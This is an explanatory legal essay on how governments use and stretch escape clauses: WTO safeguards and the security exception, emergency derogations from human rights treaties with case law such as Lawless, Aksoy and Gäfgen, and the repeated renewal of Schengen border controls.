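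However, a duty on one country is easier to avoid. The United States imposed anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties on Chinese solar products from 2011. Chinese producers then expanded in Korea, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam, and the United States turned to a safeguard that could also cover imports from those countries.

In March 2018 the United States put tariffs on steel and aluminium from most of the world, citing national security. Article XXI of GATT, the "considers necessary" clause, gives a member the right to take such measures only in listed circumstances, such as war or another emergency in international relations. In a submission titled *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2021), the US Trade Representative's office argued that WTO members had never agreed to subject this right to legal review.

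In 2019, a WTO panel ruled on Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia by road and rail. Russia claimed that Article XXI let it alone judge whether its security justified the restrictions. The panel rejected that claim and held that it could decide for itself whether an emergency in international relations existed. In such an emergency, a state could largely define its own security interests, provided that it acted in good faith and its measures had a plausible connection to those interests. The panel found that relations between Russia and Ukraine since 2014 amounted to such an emergency, and Russia won.

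Some of the countries that challenged the American metal tariffs also argued that they were in fact safeguards, which would have required the United States to conduct an injury investigation and set a time limit. USTR objected that, by this reasoning, any measure that breached a tariff concession and was designed to protect an industry from injury would be a safeguard. The panels agreed with the United States that the safeguard rules did not apply, because Article 11 of the Agreement on Safeguards excludes measures that a member takes under other parts of GATT. A government can therefore avoid the conditions for safeguards by invoking the security exception in Article XXI, although it must then meet the conditions of that article.

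In December 2022 the panels found that there was no war or comparable emergency in international relations to justify the United States' tariffs. They recommended that the United States bring the tariffs into line with WTO rules. It rejected their interpretation as "flawed", the South China Morning Post reported, and in January 2023 it appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case.

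### The position in 2026

Despite this record, governments continue to use safeguards. On 27 April 2026, the Committee on Safeguards reviewed actions that 19 members had notified since October 2025, covering 38 products, according to World Trade Scanner's *Steel Trade Wars Debated in WTO* (2026). Twelve of the actions concerned steel or other metals. Indonesia had seven cases, and Madagascar, the Philippines and Türkiye had four each. Governments notified far fewer actions under GATT, three or four a year, although the figures are not fully comparable because WTO members also notify investigations that may not lead to a safeguard.

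The likelihood of losing at the WTO may deter governments less than Sykes expected. Other members have challenged only a small share of safeguards. Even when a challenge succeeds, the industry still gets many months of protection, and the losing government can now appeal to keep the ruling from becoming binding.

The time limit has had a more definite effect. The EU's steel safeguard began in July 2018 and reached the eight-year maximum in mid-2026. In October 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing it with a system that had no such limit. The EU would admit 18.3 million tonnes of steel a year duty-free, 47 per cent less than under its 2024 quotas, and charge a 50 per cent duty on anything above that. To do this lawfully, the Commission planned to renegotiate the EU's tariff commitments under Article XXVIII of GATT. That article requires no proof of injury, but exporting countries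 that do not receive adequate compensation may withdraw equivalent concessions without waiting three years.

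## Suspending human rights in an emergency: notice, necessity and court review

Under a human rights treaty, a government facing a war or an uprising can suspend some rights at once and explain why afterwards, without the prior investigation that a trade safeguard requires. It also owes the other parties no compensation. Any restraint therefore has to come from the duty to give notice and reasons, and from courts that may examine the emergency later.

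### Three derogation clauses

The main derogation clauses are Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 27 of the American Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023) traces the European clause to a United Nations draft that later became Article 4. All three clauses allow only measures that the emergency strictly requires and that are consistent with the state's other obligations under international law. They also forbid suspending certain rights, such as freedom from torture. They differ mainly in which emergencies permit suspension and what notice the state must give.

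| Treaty | Trigger | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant, Article 4 | An officially proclaimed public emergency that threatens the life of the nation | Immediately, to the other parties through the UN Secretary-General, with the suspended provisions and the reasons |
| European Convention, Article 15 | War or another public emergency that threatens the life of the nation | To the Secretary General of the Council of Europe, with the measures and the reasons |
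| American Convention, Article 27 | War, public danger or another emergency that threatens the state's independence or security | To the other parties through the Secretary General of the Organization of American States, with the reasons |

The American Convention on Human Rights sets a test that looks easier to meet, because the emergency need not threaten the life of the nation. But the International Law Association, a worldwide society of international lawyers, explains in a 2025 report that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has offset this by requiring strict proportionality. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights has no derogation clause.

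In Europe, a notice is usually a letter with copies of the emergency laws and an explanation of their purpose. The state sends it to the Council of Europe, the 46-state organisation responsible for the Convention, which publishes it and forwards it to the other governments. The state does not have to name the rights it is suspending, though the Council's officials strongly recommend doing so.

A government may send the notice after it has acted, but not long after. Twelve days was soon enough in an Irish case, while three months was too long in a British one. A government that gives no official and public notice cannot rely on Article 15. The consequence of late notice is less clear, according to the Council of Europe's *Report on member States' practice in relation to derogations from the ECHR* (2023). In 1958 the European Commission of Human Rights, which examined complaints alongside the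 Court until 1999, criticised the British delay but did not invalidate the derogation. The Inter-American Court treats a failure to notify as a separate breach, as it did in a 2007 judgment against Ecuador.

### What the European Court asks first

When somebody complains about an emergency measure, the European Court does not begin with the derogation. It first asks whether the measure breaches a Convention right at all. Several rights already allow restrictions for purposes such as public safety or health, and a measure within those limits needs no derogation. If the measure would otherwise be a breach, the Court asks three more questions:

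- Was there a war or a public emergency that threatened the life of the nation?
- Did the emergency strictly require the measure?
- Was the measure consistent with the state's other international obligations?

This order suits the way governments write their notices. They usually state that their measures "may" involve a derogation, without conceding that the measures go beyond the Convention's ordinary limits. As a result, the Court can decide a case without examining the derogation. Romania, for example, notified a derogation in March 2020 and imposed a general lockdown. When an applicant complained that the lockdown had deprived him of his liberty, the Court held in 2021 that the right to liberty did not apply to his case. He had raised no other right, so the Court did not need to examine the derogation.

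The Court has also given a government extra latitude without any derogation. In *Hassan v. the United Kingdom* (2014), British forces had detained a man during an international armed conflict. The United Kingdom had sent no notice of derogation, and the detention fitted none of the Convention's listed grounds. The Court nevertheless read the right to liberty in the light of the Geneva Conventions and found no breach. Several judges disagreed, arguing that the United Kingdom could lawfully have interned him only by derogating. No state has derogated for military operations outside its territory, and the judgment gives governments less reason to do so.

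### The margin of appreciation

If the Court does examine the derogation, it leaves national authorities a wide margin of appreciation. In its 1978 ruling on Ireland's challenge to British detention without trial in Northern Ireland, the Court reasoned that national authorities are better placed than an international judge to decide whether an emergency exists and what it requires, because they are in direct and continuous contact with the crisis.

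The margin has limits, because the Court still decides whether a measure went further than the emergency strictly required. It considers how important the right is and how long the emergency has lasted. It also asks whether ordinary law would have been enough, whether the government kept reviewing the need for the measure, and what protected people against abuse. Governments have lost more often on these points than on whether there was an emergency.

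The European Court of Human Rights has never required an emergency to be temporary, although its factsheet *Derogation in time of emergency* (2022) describes derogation itself as temporary. The United Kingdom derogated because of terrorism connected with Northern Ireland from 1957 to 1984 and again from 1988 to 2001, and the Court accepted that an emergency could continue for many years. In a 2020 Turkish case, it added that it applies the strict necessity test more stringently as an emergency becomes less intense. A government can therefore still derogate during a long emergency, but the measures it can take under the derogation should gradually narrow.

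### Cases that governments won

From July to December 1957, Ireland held a suspected member of the Irish Republican Army in a military camp without bringing him before a judge. In *Lawless v. Ireland* (1961), the Court defined an emergency as an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organised life of the community. It found that Ireland faced one because a secret army was operating there, was endangering relations with the United Kingdom and had become steadily more violent since the autumn of 1956.

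The Court then accepted that neither the ordinary courts nor special criminal courts could have restored order. It also relied on the protections that came with the detention power. Parliament supervised its use, a Detention Commission provided a further check, and the government promised to release anyone who undertook to obey the law. The government released Lawless as soon as he gave that undertaking.

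In *Brannigan and McBride v. the United Kingdom* (1993), a derogation allowed a government to keep a practice that the Court had already condemned. On 29 November 1988, the Court had ruled that the United Kingdom broke the Convention by failing to bring terrorist suspects promptly before a judge. Instead of changing the practice, the government derogated on 23 December, and the police went on holding suspects for up to seven days without a judge's involvement. They held one of the two applicants for more than six days.

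The police had had this power since 1974, so the timing suggests that the government was responding to the judgment rather than to new violence. The Court nevertheless accepted the derogation as a genuine response to the continuing emergency. Northern Ireland's judiciary was small and vulnerable to attack, and the government feared that involving judges in these detentions would weaken public confidence in their independence. The Court held that the decision not to involve them was within the government's margin of appreciation.

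### Cases that governments lost

Turkey made a similar argument three years later and lost. It had held a man for at least fourteen days without access to a judge, on suspicion of helping Kurdish militants. In *Aksoy v. Turkey* (1996), the Court accepted that there was an emergency in the south-east of the country, but found that Turkey had not explained in any detail why judges could not supervise the detention. It also found that such a long detention without access to a judge had left the man vulnerable to torture. A state must therefore give more than a general reference to terrorism to justify the lack of court supervision, at least for a detention this long.

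In the Greek case of 1969, the European Commission of Human Rights found that there had been no emergency threatening the life of the nation. Army officers had seized power in April 1967 and notified a derogation the following month. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands complained. Greece replied that the Commission could not control how a revolutionary government kept itself in power, but the Commission decided that it could review the derogation.

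Greece then denounced the Convention and left the Council of Europe to avoid a formal finding by the other governments and possible expulsion. It rejoined in 1974, after democracy returned. The review had shown that the emergency was not real, but a government that could no longer justify its derogation could still withdraw from the treaty.

*Dareskizb Ltd v. Armenia* (2021) arose from protests over Armenia's presidential election of 2008. During the protests, the president declared a state of emergency in the capital, Yerevan, and restricted the media. Security officers twice stopped an opposition newspaper from printing. In this case too, the Court found that the government had not shown that the protests threatened the life of the nation, even if some were violent. The judgment came thirteen years after the derogation, which had lasted only 17 days.

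*A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009) concerned a British response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government believed that some foreigners were supporting al-Qaeda. It could not deport all of them, because some risked ill-treatment in their home countries, so Parliament allowed it to detain them indefinitely without charge. Eleven detainees argued that there was no emergency, since no attack was imminent and no other European state had derogated. The Court disagreed, holding that a government need not wait for a disaster before acting.

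But the Court rejected the detentions. British citizens were also involved in the networks, and the government could not detain them under this power. The measure therefore discriminated against foreigners and left much of the danger unaddressed.

The House of Lords, then the highest British court, had reached the same conclusion in December 2004, more than four years earlier. It accepted that there was an emergency but quashed the order that gave the derogation effect in British law. The detention power remained in force until Parliament repealed it in March 2005, and the government then placed the remaining detainees under control orders.

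Turkey notified a derogation six days after the attempted coup of 15 July 2016 and later detained Mehmet Hasan Altan, a journalist. The Turkish Constitutional Court found that the authorities had no strong evidence against him, and the European Court of Human Rights agreed in *Mehmet Hasan Altan v. Turkey* (2018). The European Court accepted that the attempted coup was an emergency, but held that no emergency strictly requires detaining a person without reasonable suspicion.

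The Court has since ruled against Turkey in many similar cases. In several, Turkey had detained people under a law that it had not changed for the emergency, so there was no derogating measure for Article 15 to justify. Turkey has not always complied. In February 2022 the committee of governments that supervises judgments concluded that Turkey was refusing to carry out a 2019 ruling, because it had not released the applicant, Kavala.

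By the Council of Europe's count, the Court and the Commission had found three derogations invalid by December 2022: the Greek one, the British one of 2001 and the Armenian one. Turkey's is not among them, because in Altan's case the Court ruled against his detention but not against the derogation as a whole. The number is small partly because few derogations have been challenged.

### The pandemic and the war in Ukraine

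Only 17 of the Convention's 46 parties have ever derogated. Ten of them did so over COVID-19, more than in any earlier crisis. Most of these derogations ended within six months. The main exception was Georgia, which derogated in March 2020 and later extended the emergency legislation behind the derogation until January 2023. Latvia derogated three times, and its later notices affected fewer rights.

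Governments disagreed about whether the pandemic required a derogation. Belgium, Lithuania and Poland considered one and concluded that the ordinary limits on rights already permitted their restrictions. Latvia thought that restricting everyone without assessing individual cases went beyond what those limits permitted, and Estonia expected the Court to take that view in many cases. The Czech government's human rights commissioner suggested derogating to gain a wider margin of appreciation, but the foreign ministry refused, partly because it wanted the country to be seen to respect its international commitments.

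Ukraine has sent a much longer series of notices. In August 2014, during the fighting in the east, it allowed preventive detention for up to 30 days with a prosecutor's consent and no court order. It notified the Council of Europe in June 2015, almost ten months later. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine sent a notice within days, covering many more rights.

In April 2024, in its twentieth notice since 2015, Ukraine narrowed its derogations, although the war continued. It withdrew them for the bans on forced labour and discrimination and the right to an effective remedy, among others, but kept them for rights such as private life, free expression, assembly, property and freedom of movement.

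Ukraine reported a further change in January 2025, after its Constitutional Court struck down a rule that automatically extended detention for up to two months when no court could consider the extension. Other special rules for criminal cases remained, and for these Ukraine kept its derogation from the rights to liberty, a fair trial and private life. It also listed the right to an effective remedy again, so the 2024 narrowing was not complete.

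Derogation notices let other governments follow which powers a state claims and which it gives up, but they don't guarantee that a court will review the derogation. When a case from eastern Ukraine reached the European Court of Human Rights in 2017, neither side asked the Court to assess the derogation, and it did not.

### Emergencies without notice

The International Law Association found that states declare far more emergencies at home than they report internationally. Some notify one treaty body and not another. Ten states derogated from the American Convention over COVID-19, but only Chile, Ecuador, Guatemala and Peru also notified the United Nations under the Covenant. Many notices arrive weeks or months late or give little detail.

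Some governments use emergency powers without declaring an emergency. Russia fought a war in Chechnya from 1999 without declaring an emergency or derogating from the European Convention on Human Rights. Nigeria's legislature did not renew a state of emergency in three north-eastern states in late 2014, but daily operations there changed little. Governments may also write emergency powers into ordinary law, where they have no expiry date.

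To find such cases, the Association examined the documents from the UN's periodic human rights reviews of 193 states, up to the summer of 2019. Most did not mention an emergency, but news reports and other outside sources revealed several emergencies that were missing from the documents. This method can show that the official record is incomplete, but it does not give a reliable count of undeclared emergencies.

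A government that gives no notice cannot use the derogation clause, and the Association argues that courts should judge its measures at least as strictly as those of a government that gave notice. These consequences matter only if someone brings a case before a court or committee with jurisdiction. Even then, human rights bodies often take the emergency into account when they assess whether a restriction was proportionate, as the European Court did, in a different way, in *Hassan*. So a government can bypass the derogation clause and still receive some of the latitude it offers.

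### Which governments derogate, and why

It is puzzling that governments give notice at all when it is so easy to avoid. In *Emergency and Escape*, Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss (2011) argue that derogation is a rational response to political uncertainty at home, drawing on new global datasets of derogations and states of emergency from 1976 to 2007. A government in a serious crisis may worry that voters will punish it, judges will strike down its measures or interest groups will oppose them. The three scholars suggest that derogating gives the government time and legal breathing space, and signals to voters, judges and interest groups that the restrictions are lawful and temporary.

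The study found that democracies were the most likely to derogate. This fits the argument, because a ruler who controls the courts and cannot lose an election has little need to reassure anyone. It also makes the effect of the clause hard to measure. If the governments that send notices already answer to judges and voters, that accountability may restrain them rather than the treaty. The British detentions after 2001 are consistent with this, since the House of Lords and Parliament ended them.

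Chaudhry, Comstock and Heiss report in *Pandemic Pass?* that the states that derogated during the pandemic were not the ones the 2011 study would have predicted. One possible reason is that several established democracies decided their health measures needed no derogation. The earlier finding may therefore hold better for wars and uprisings, in which governments detain people without trial, than for emergencies in which they mostly restrict movement and gatherings.

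### Does derogation entrench emergencies?

Critics object that derogation makes exceptional powers seem normal. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly warned in 2020 that long emergencies and derogations accustom people to greater interference with their rights. Chaudhry and colleagues note that governments often present restrictions as temporary but find them difficult to reverse. Turkey's state of emergency lasted from 2016 to 2018, but its decrees made about 1,000 permanent changes to national law. The government also dismissed more than 125,000 people from public service.

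Defenders, including the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, reply that a derogation notice can make clear that emergency measures are exceptional and do not set the ordinary standard. If a government defends a lockdown under the ordinary limits on rights, and a court agrees, those limits become wider for everyone in normal times too. Latvia gave a similar reason for derogating during the pandemic. The Council of Europe answers that a domestic state of emergency would also mark the measures as exceptional, so a government does not need a derogation for that purpose alone.

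The evidence does not settle the dispute. Most pandemic derogations were short, which supports the defenders, but according to *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, it is still unknown whether they increased the risk of abuse. Emergencies have also lasted for decades in countries where the treaty notice can hardly be the cause. Syria's, for example, began in 1963, before the Covenant existed, and lasted until 2011.

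The length of a derogation does not reliably show how long the emergency powers last. France derogated after the terrorist attacks of November 2015 and ended the derogation two years later. By then it had moved the emergency measures into ordinary law, with stricter supervision by judges, and considered that the measures no longer required a derogation.

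## Obligations that no emergency can suspend

Even a government that meets every condition for derogation may not suspend certain rights, which lawyers call non-derogable. The three human rights treaties have four of these rights in common and differ on the rest.

| Right | European Convention (1950) | Covenant (1966) | American Convention (1969) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | Yes, except deaths from lawful acts of war | Yes | Yes |
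| Freedom from torture and other ill-treatment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Freedom from slavery and servitude | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No punishment under retroactive criminal laws | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recognition as a person before the law | No | Yes | Yes |
| Freedom of conscience and religion | No | Yes | Yes |
| No imprisonment for being unable to fulfil a contract | No | Yes | No |
| Rights of the family and the child, and to a name and a nationality | No | No | Yes |
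| Taking part in government | No | No | Yes |
| Court remedies essential to protect the listed rights | No | No | Yes |

States can join later protocols that add obligations they cannot suspend, even in an emergency. The European Court of Human Rights notes in its guide that these include the European protocols' limits on the death penalty and their ban on trying a person twice for the same offence.

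A right that cannot be suspended may still have limits, although the ban on torture has none. The UN Human Rights Committee explains in *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) that a state may restrict how people practise their religion, in an emergency as in normal times, if it meets the ordinary conditions for doing so.

### Why a right is on the list

Some rights are on the list because they are also peremptory norms, which are rules of general international law that no treaty can override. The Committee gives the right to life and the ban on torture as examples.

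Other rights are on the list because suspending them could never help a state deal with an emergency. The Committee's examples are freedom of religion and the ban on imprisoning people who cannot fulfil a contract. The derogation clause already forbids measures that the emergency does not strictly require, but if these rights were not listed, a government could claim that its own emergency required suspending them and ask a court for latitude.

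Court remedies are on the American list because the other rights depend on them. For example, a ban on torture does little to protect a prisoner whom no judge can see. In *Habeas Corpus in Emergency Situations* (1987), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights suggested that the drafters included these remedies because they knew that governments in the region had committed or tolerated disappearances, torture and murder. The Court also held that suspending rights to undermine democracy is never legitimate, which helps explain why the list includes the right to take part in government.

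### How interpretation lengthened the lists

The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights requested the 1987 opinion on habeas corpus, the procedure by which a judge has a detainee brought to court and decides whether the detention is lawful. Some states assumed they could suspend it and held people for up to fifteen days without outside contact. The text seemed to support them, because the article on personal liberty, which contains habeas corpus, is not on the American Convention's list of rights that cannot be suspended.

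The Court unanimously ruled against them. It reasoned that even in an emergency, governments cannot suspend the rights to life and humane treatment, or the court remedies essential to protect them. Habeas corpus is one of these remedies because it lets a judge check that a detainee is alive and unharmed, so it must remain available even when a government lawfully suspends the right to liberty. The Commission's president told the Court that effective habeas corpus could have prevented thousands of forced disappearances.

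Under this ruling, a government may still detain people on emergency grounds that ordinary law would not allow. But a judge can check whether the detention stays within the emergency decree and is proportionate.

Uruguay asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights which remedies counted as essential. In *Judicial Guarantees in States of Emergency* (1987), the Court replied that a remedy has to work in practice. A right to go to court is illusory if the judges lack independence, delay their decisions without justification or cannot enforce them. The Court concluded that the basic rules of due process cannot be suspended in an emergency either, where these remedies depend on them.

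The UN Human Rights Committee had less text to rely on, because the Covenant's list of rights that cannot be suspended does not mention court remedies. In 2001 it nevertheless concluded that no emergency permits hostage-taking, secret detention or the inhumane treatment of prisoners, all of which it considered contrary to general international law. It also ruled out forced population transfers that amount to crimes against humanity.

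The Committee saw no justification for suspending certain elements of a fair trial in other emergencies, since the laws of war guarantee them even during armed conflict. It also held that detainees must always be able to ask a court to rule without delay on whether their detention is lawful, because the rights listed as non-suspendable depend on this.

A government could object that the drafters deliberately left these protections off the list. In the North Korean case of 1997, the Committee had treated the lack of a withdrawal clause as deliberate, yet in 2001 it added protections that the drafters had not listed. Its general comments are also not legally binding. The additions based on general international law or the laws of war are the hardest to dispute, because Article 4 forbids measures that conflict with a state's other international obligations.

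The European Court of Human Rights lets a state delay a detainee's access to a judge for as long as the emergency strictly requires, rather than setting a fixed limit. Under this test, it accepted the British detentions in *Brannigan and McBride*, partly because suspects could still challenge their arrest through habeas corpus, but rejected the longer Turkish detention in *Aksoy*.

### The ticking-bomb argument

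In the best-known argument against an absolute ban on torture, the police have captured a terrorist who has hidden a bomb. The argument has six premises, and critics dispute each of them.

- *A deadly attack is imminent.* Officials usually have incomplete intelligence and may be wrong about the attack or its timing.
- *The prisoner knows how to stop it.* The police may have the wrong person, or someone who knows very little.
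- *Torture will produce the truth in time.* A prisoner who knows the deadline only has to hold out or lie until it passes, and checking a false answer wastes time.
- *Nothing else will work.* Officials under pressure can rarely be sure of this, and may give up on ordinary questioning too early.
- *Saving many lives justifies torturing one person.* Some critics hold that torture denies a person's dignity in a way that no benefit can justify. Others are willing to weigh the benefits, but would also count the harm that follows when a state adopts torture as a method.
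- *The law should therefore allow it.* A legal exception would also cover officials who wrongly believed that the other premises were true. A state that wanted torture to be available at short notice would also have to train people for it.

The first four premises are factual, and uncertainty about them compounds. If officials are 80 per cent sure of each one, and the four are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. A defender could reply that a 41 per cent chance of saving a thousand people is still worth taking. The factual objections therefore weaken the argument but do not refute it.

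The last premise is more vulnerable, because someone can believe that torture would be right in an extreme case and still want the law to forbid it. After the attacks of September 2001, the American lawyer Alan Dershowitz proposed that judges should issue torture warrants, so that officials would at least act openly and answer for what they did. Critics replied that warrants would make torture an ordinary legal procedure, and that a judge with little time would have to rely on what the officials said. Another option is to keep the ban, prosecute an official who breaks it and let the court consider the circumstances in sentencing, as a German court did in 2004.

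### Gäfgen: threats made to save a child

In September 2002 Magnus Gäfgen, a law student, killed an eleven-year-old boy in Frankfurt and demanded a million euros from the parents. The police watched him collect the ransom and arrested him, but did not know that the boy was dead. Under questioning, Gäfgen claimed that two other men were holding the boy in a hut by a lake.

The next morning, Frankfurt's deputy police chief ordered an officer to threaten Gäfgen with severe pain and, if necessary, to have it inflicted. The officer told Gäfgen that a specialist was on the way by helicopter. About ten minutes later, he revealed where the body was.

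The case met some of the argument's premises. The police had the right man, and Gäfgen quickly told the truth when threatened. But the boy was already dead, and it is unclear whether the threat was the only option left. The deputy chief's heads of department had repeatedly opposed it and proposed questioning Gäfgen further and having him meet the boy's family.

A Frankfurt court convicted both policemen, rejecting their defence of necessity because German law protects human dignity without exception. It imposed only suspended fines of €3,600 and €10,800, and the deputy chief later became head of another police department.

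In *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that police had threatened a kidnapping suspect to try to save a boy's life, but still found a breach of the ban on ill-treatment. It held that the ban applies whatever the authorities' motive, even when a life is at risk. It classed the threat as inhuman treatment, which is less serious than torture. It also considered the officers' "almost token fines" too light to deter others, so courts must punish breaches of the ban with more than nominal penalties.

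According to ECHR Blog's *Gäfgen Grand Chamber Judgment* (2010), the judges split eleven to six. They rejected Gäfgen's complaint that his murder trial had been unfair by the same vote. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Threat of Torture during Interrogation Amounts to Inhuman Treatment* explains that the German courts had excluded the confessions he made because of the threat, but not the physical evidence they led to. The police can therefore sometimes gain usable evidence from a breach, which makes the ban less of a deterrent.

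Germany did not ask for an exception to the ban. Oette recalls in *Gäfgen before the European Court of Human Rights* that the German courts and both parties agreed that the ban was absolute. The parties mainly disputed what Germany owed Gäfgen after breaking it.

### Saadi: no balancing against a security risk

Two years earlier, in the case of Nassim Saadi, governments had asked the Court to relax the rule. Italy suspected Saadi, a Tunisian, of links to terrorism and wanted to deport him to Tunisia, where he risked ill-treatment. Earlier judgments barred states from sending anyone to a country where they faced a real risk of such treatment. Italy and the United Kingdom, which intervened in the case, argued that international terrorism had called those judgments into question, as ASIL's *Saadi v Italy* reports.

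The British government distinguished ill-treatment by the state itself from ill-treatment by another country after a deportation. For deportations, it wanted courts to weigh the risk to the deportee against the danger to the public. In *Saadi v. Italy*, the European Court of Human Rights refused, because protection against ill-treatment is absolute. It added that a person's dangerousness does not reduce the risk that he will be tortured.

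Governments can still dispute whether the risk is real. Italy had asked Tunisia to promise not to mistreat Saadi, but Tunisia answered only in general terms, which the Court found insufficient. A government that wants to deport someone therefore has to show that the person would be safe, however dangerous it believes them to be.

### Evading the ban by redefining torture

A government can also accept that the ban is absolute but argue that its methods are not torture. In 1971 the security forces in Northern Ireland used five techniques on fourteen detainees. They put hoods over the men's heads, made them stand against a wall for hours, subjected them to continuous noise, and deprived them of sleep and of adequate food and drink. In 1976 the European Commission of Human Rights classed their combined use as torture.

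In *Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (1978), the Court disagreed, holding that the techniques were inhuman and degrading but had not caused suffering of the intensity and cruelty implied by the word "torture". This made little legal difference in Europe, because the Convention bans both torture and inhuman treatment absolutely. The United Kingdom had already given up the techniques in 1972.

The distinction mattered much more in the United States, where a criminal statute covered torture but not every form of cruel treatment. In a memorandum of 1 August 2002, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, interpreted that statute narrowly. Under its reading, physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death, and mental harm only if it lasted for months or years. The office cited the Court's 1978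 judgment as evidence that harsh methods could fall short of torture. It also argued that necessity might excuse an interrogator who did commit torture.

A second memorandum, issued the same day, approved ten techniques for use on one prisoner, Abu Zubaydah. They included waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a cloth on the prisoner's face so that he feels he is drowning. The CIA waterboarded him at least 83 times that month. The Justice Department withdrew the first memorandum in 2004, after it leaked to the press, and replaced it with one that rejected the earlier definition of severe pain.

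In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the CIA had tortured Abu Zubaydah at a secret prison in Poland. It held Poland responsible for its part but had no jurisdiction over the United States, which is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights.

### What makes a floor hold

An obligation that no emergency can suspend is easier to keep when it forbids a specific act. A government that is losing a war can still refrain from torturing prisoners, but it may be unable to give every suspect a prompt trial. States are also more willing to accept a ban without exceptions if it covers a narrow range of conduct.

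But if the ban on torture is too narrow, a government may do anything that falls just short of it. The boundary also has to be clear, but "severe pain" is a matter of degree. The European Convention reduces this problem by also banning inhuman and degrading treatment. In *Gäfgen*, the policemen's threat breached the Convention even though the Court did not class it as torture.

Finally, someone other than the government that invokes the emergency has to decide what the ban covers. Lawyers in the executive branch, which wanted to use the techniques, wrote the American memoranda. The memoranda were secret, so no court could correct them before the CIA relied on them.

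Outside reviewers also need access to the places where abuse may happen. By 2001 the UN Human Rights Committee had criticised thirteen states for suspending non-derogable rights or having laws that put them at risk. It sometimes learned of an emergency only by chance, while considering a state's periodic report. The International Law Association notes that the torture documented during anti-terrorism emergencies took place in unsupervised interrogations, some at secret detention sites.

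## Schengen border controls: temporary measures that lasted years

People normally travel between countries in the Schengen area without border checks. The rule began with a 1985 agreement between France, West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. It is now EU law, and it also applies in Iceland, Norway, Switzerland and Liechtenstein, though not in Ireland. The Schengen Borders Code, an EU regulation, allows a government to bring back checks when it faces a serious threat to public policy or internal security.

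Unlike human rights derogations, border controls under the Code have a maximum length. But after 2015 several governments kept their controls for years by starting a new period whenever the old one ran out.

### The exceptions before 2024

Until 2024 the Code offered three procedures.

| Procedure | Situation | Longest duration | Notice and approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 25 | A foreseeable threat | 30 days or the threat's expected length, renewable up to six months in total | The government notified the Commission and the other members in advance, with reasons |
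| Article 28 | An unforeseeable threat that required immediate action | Two months | The government could act at once and notify at the same time |
| Article 29 | Exceptional circumstances that put the whole area at risk | Two years | The Council, where the governments sit, had to recommend the controls on a proposal from the Commission |

Articles 25 and 28 allowed a government to decide alone to reintroduce border controls, but only as a last resort and in proportion to the threat. The European Commission, which enforces EU law, had to issue an opinion if it doubted that controls planned under Article 25 met those conditions, and any other member state could issue one too. An opinion did not oblige the government to stop.

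### How six months became eight years

Austria brought back checks at its borders with Slovenia and Hungary in mid-September 2015, when large numbers of migrants were arriving. *Backtracking or defending free movement within the Schengen Area?* (Cebulak and Morvillo, 2023) shows that Austria then changed both its reasons and its legal basis. It cited the influx of migrants, the security situation in Europe, terrorism and organised crime, and later COVID-19, and it used all three procedures at different times. The Council's last recommendation under Article 29 expired on 10 November 2017, but Austria continued the controls under Article 25, with a new order every six months. In April 2023 Slovenian officials complained that Austria had renewed them for the seventeenth time in a row.

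Temporary controls could last for years because the six-month limit applied to each threat, and the government itself described the threat. Unlike the WTO's safeguard rules, the Code also set no waiting period between sets of controls.

France has had border controls since 2015. Its highest administrative court, the Council of State, upheld them in 2017, reasoning that a renewed threat could count as a new one. Germany has checked travellers at the Austrian border continuously since 2015. In May 2023 Denmark, Norway and Sweden also had controls for reasons other than COVID-19.

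The Commission received a notification each time, but it issued only one opinion, in October 2015, on the German and Austrian controls.

### The €36 fine: NW v. Landespolizeidirektion Steiermark

In August and November 2019, Austrian border guards stopped an Austrian scholar of EU law, identified in court papers as NW, as he entered from Slovenia. After confirming that this was a border control rather than an ordinary identity check, he refused to show his passport. Austria fined him €36. He challenged the checks and the fine before a regional court in Styria, which asked the EU's Court of Justice whether controls could continue for years through an unbroken series of six-month orders.

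The Court's adviser on the case, Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe, would have let governments start a new period of controls when a threat persisted, provided that they justified each renewal more strictly than the last. He argued that a threat may last longer than anyone expects, and that a strict limit would force a government to lift controls it still needed, a result he called "unacceptable, and indeed absurd".

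On 26 April 2022 the Court of Justice rejected his approach and held that six months was an absolute maximum for any one threat. It read the exception narrowly because the absence of border checks is one of the EU's main achievements, and restarting the period for the same threat would have allowed indefinite controls. The Court also reasoned that the lawmakers had set a longer limit where they wanted one, as with the two years in Article 29. It accepted that a threat could last longer than six months, but said the lawmakers had considered that enough time for a government to find other ways of dealing with it.

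Pingen (2022) explains in *CJEU Rules on Reintroduction of Internal Border Checks* that a government could start a new period of border controls only if it faced a new threat distinct from the first. It also could not punish a traveller for refusing to show a passport at an unlawful control. Germany had argued that governments could exceed the limits in the Schengen Borders Code because the EU treaties leave public order and security to the member states. The Court rejected this argument because the Code already took those responsibilities into account.

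The judges did not say how different a new threat had to be. They left the Austrian court to assess that, but indicated that Austria had not shown a new threat. On 1 June 2022 the Styrian court declared the checks unlawful and annulled the fine.

### What governments did next

The day after the judgment, Bavaria's interior minister called on the German authorities to use all the leeway that EU law left them. Austria, Germany, France, Denmark, Sweden and Norway began another round of controls in May 2022. Sweden relied partly on shortcomings at the EU's external borders, a ground that fell under Article 29 and required a Council recommendation. Austria repeated its older reasons and added that the war in Ukraine might lead to weapons being smuggled into the EU.

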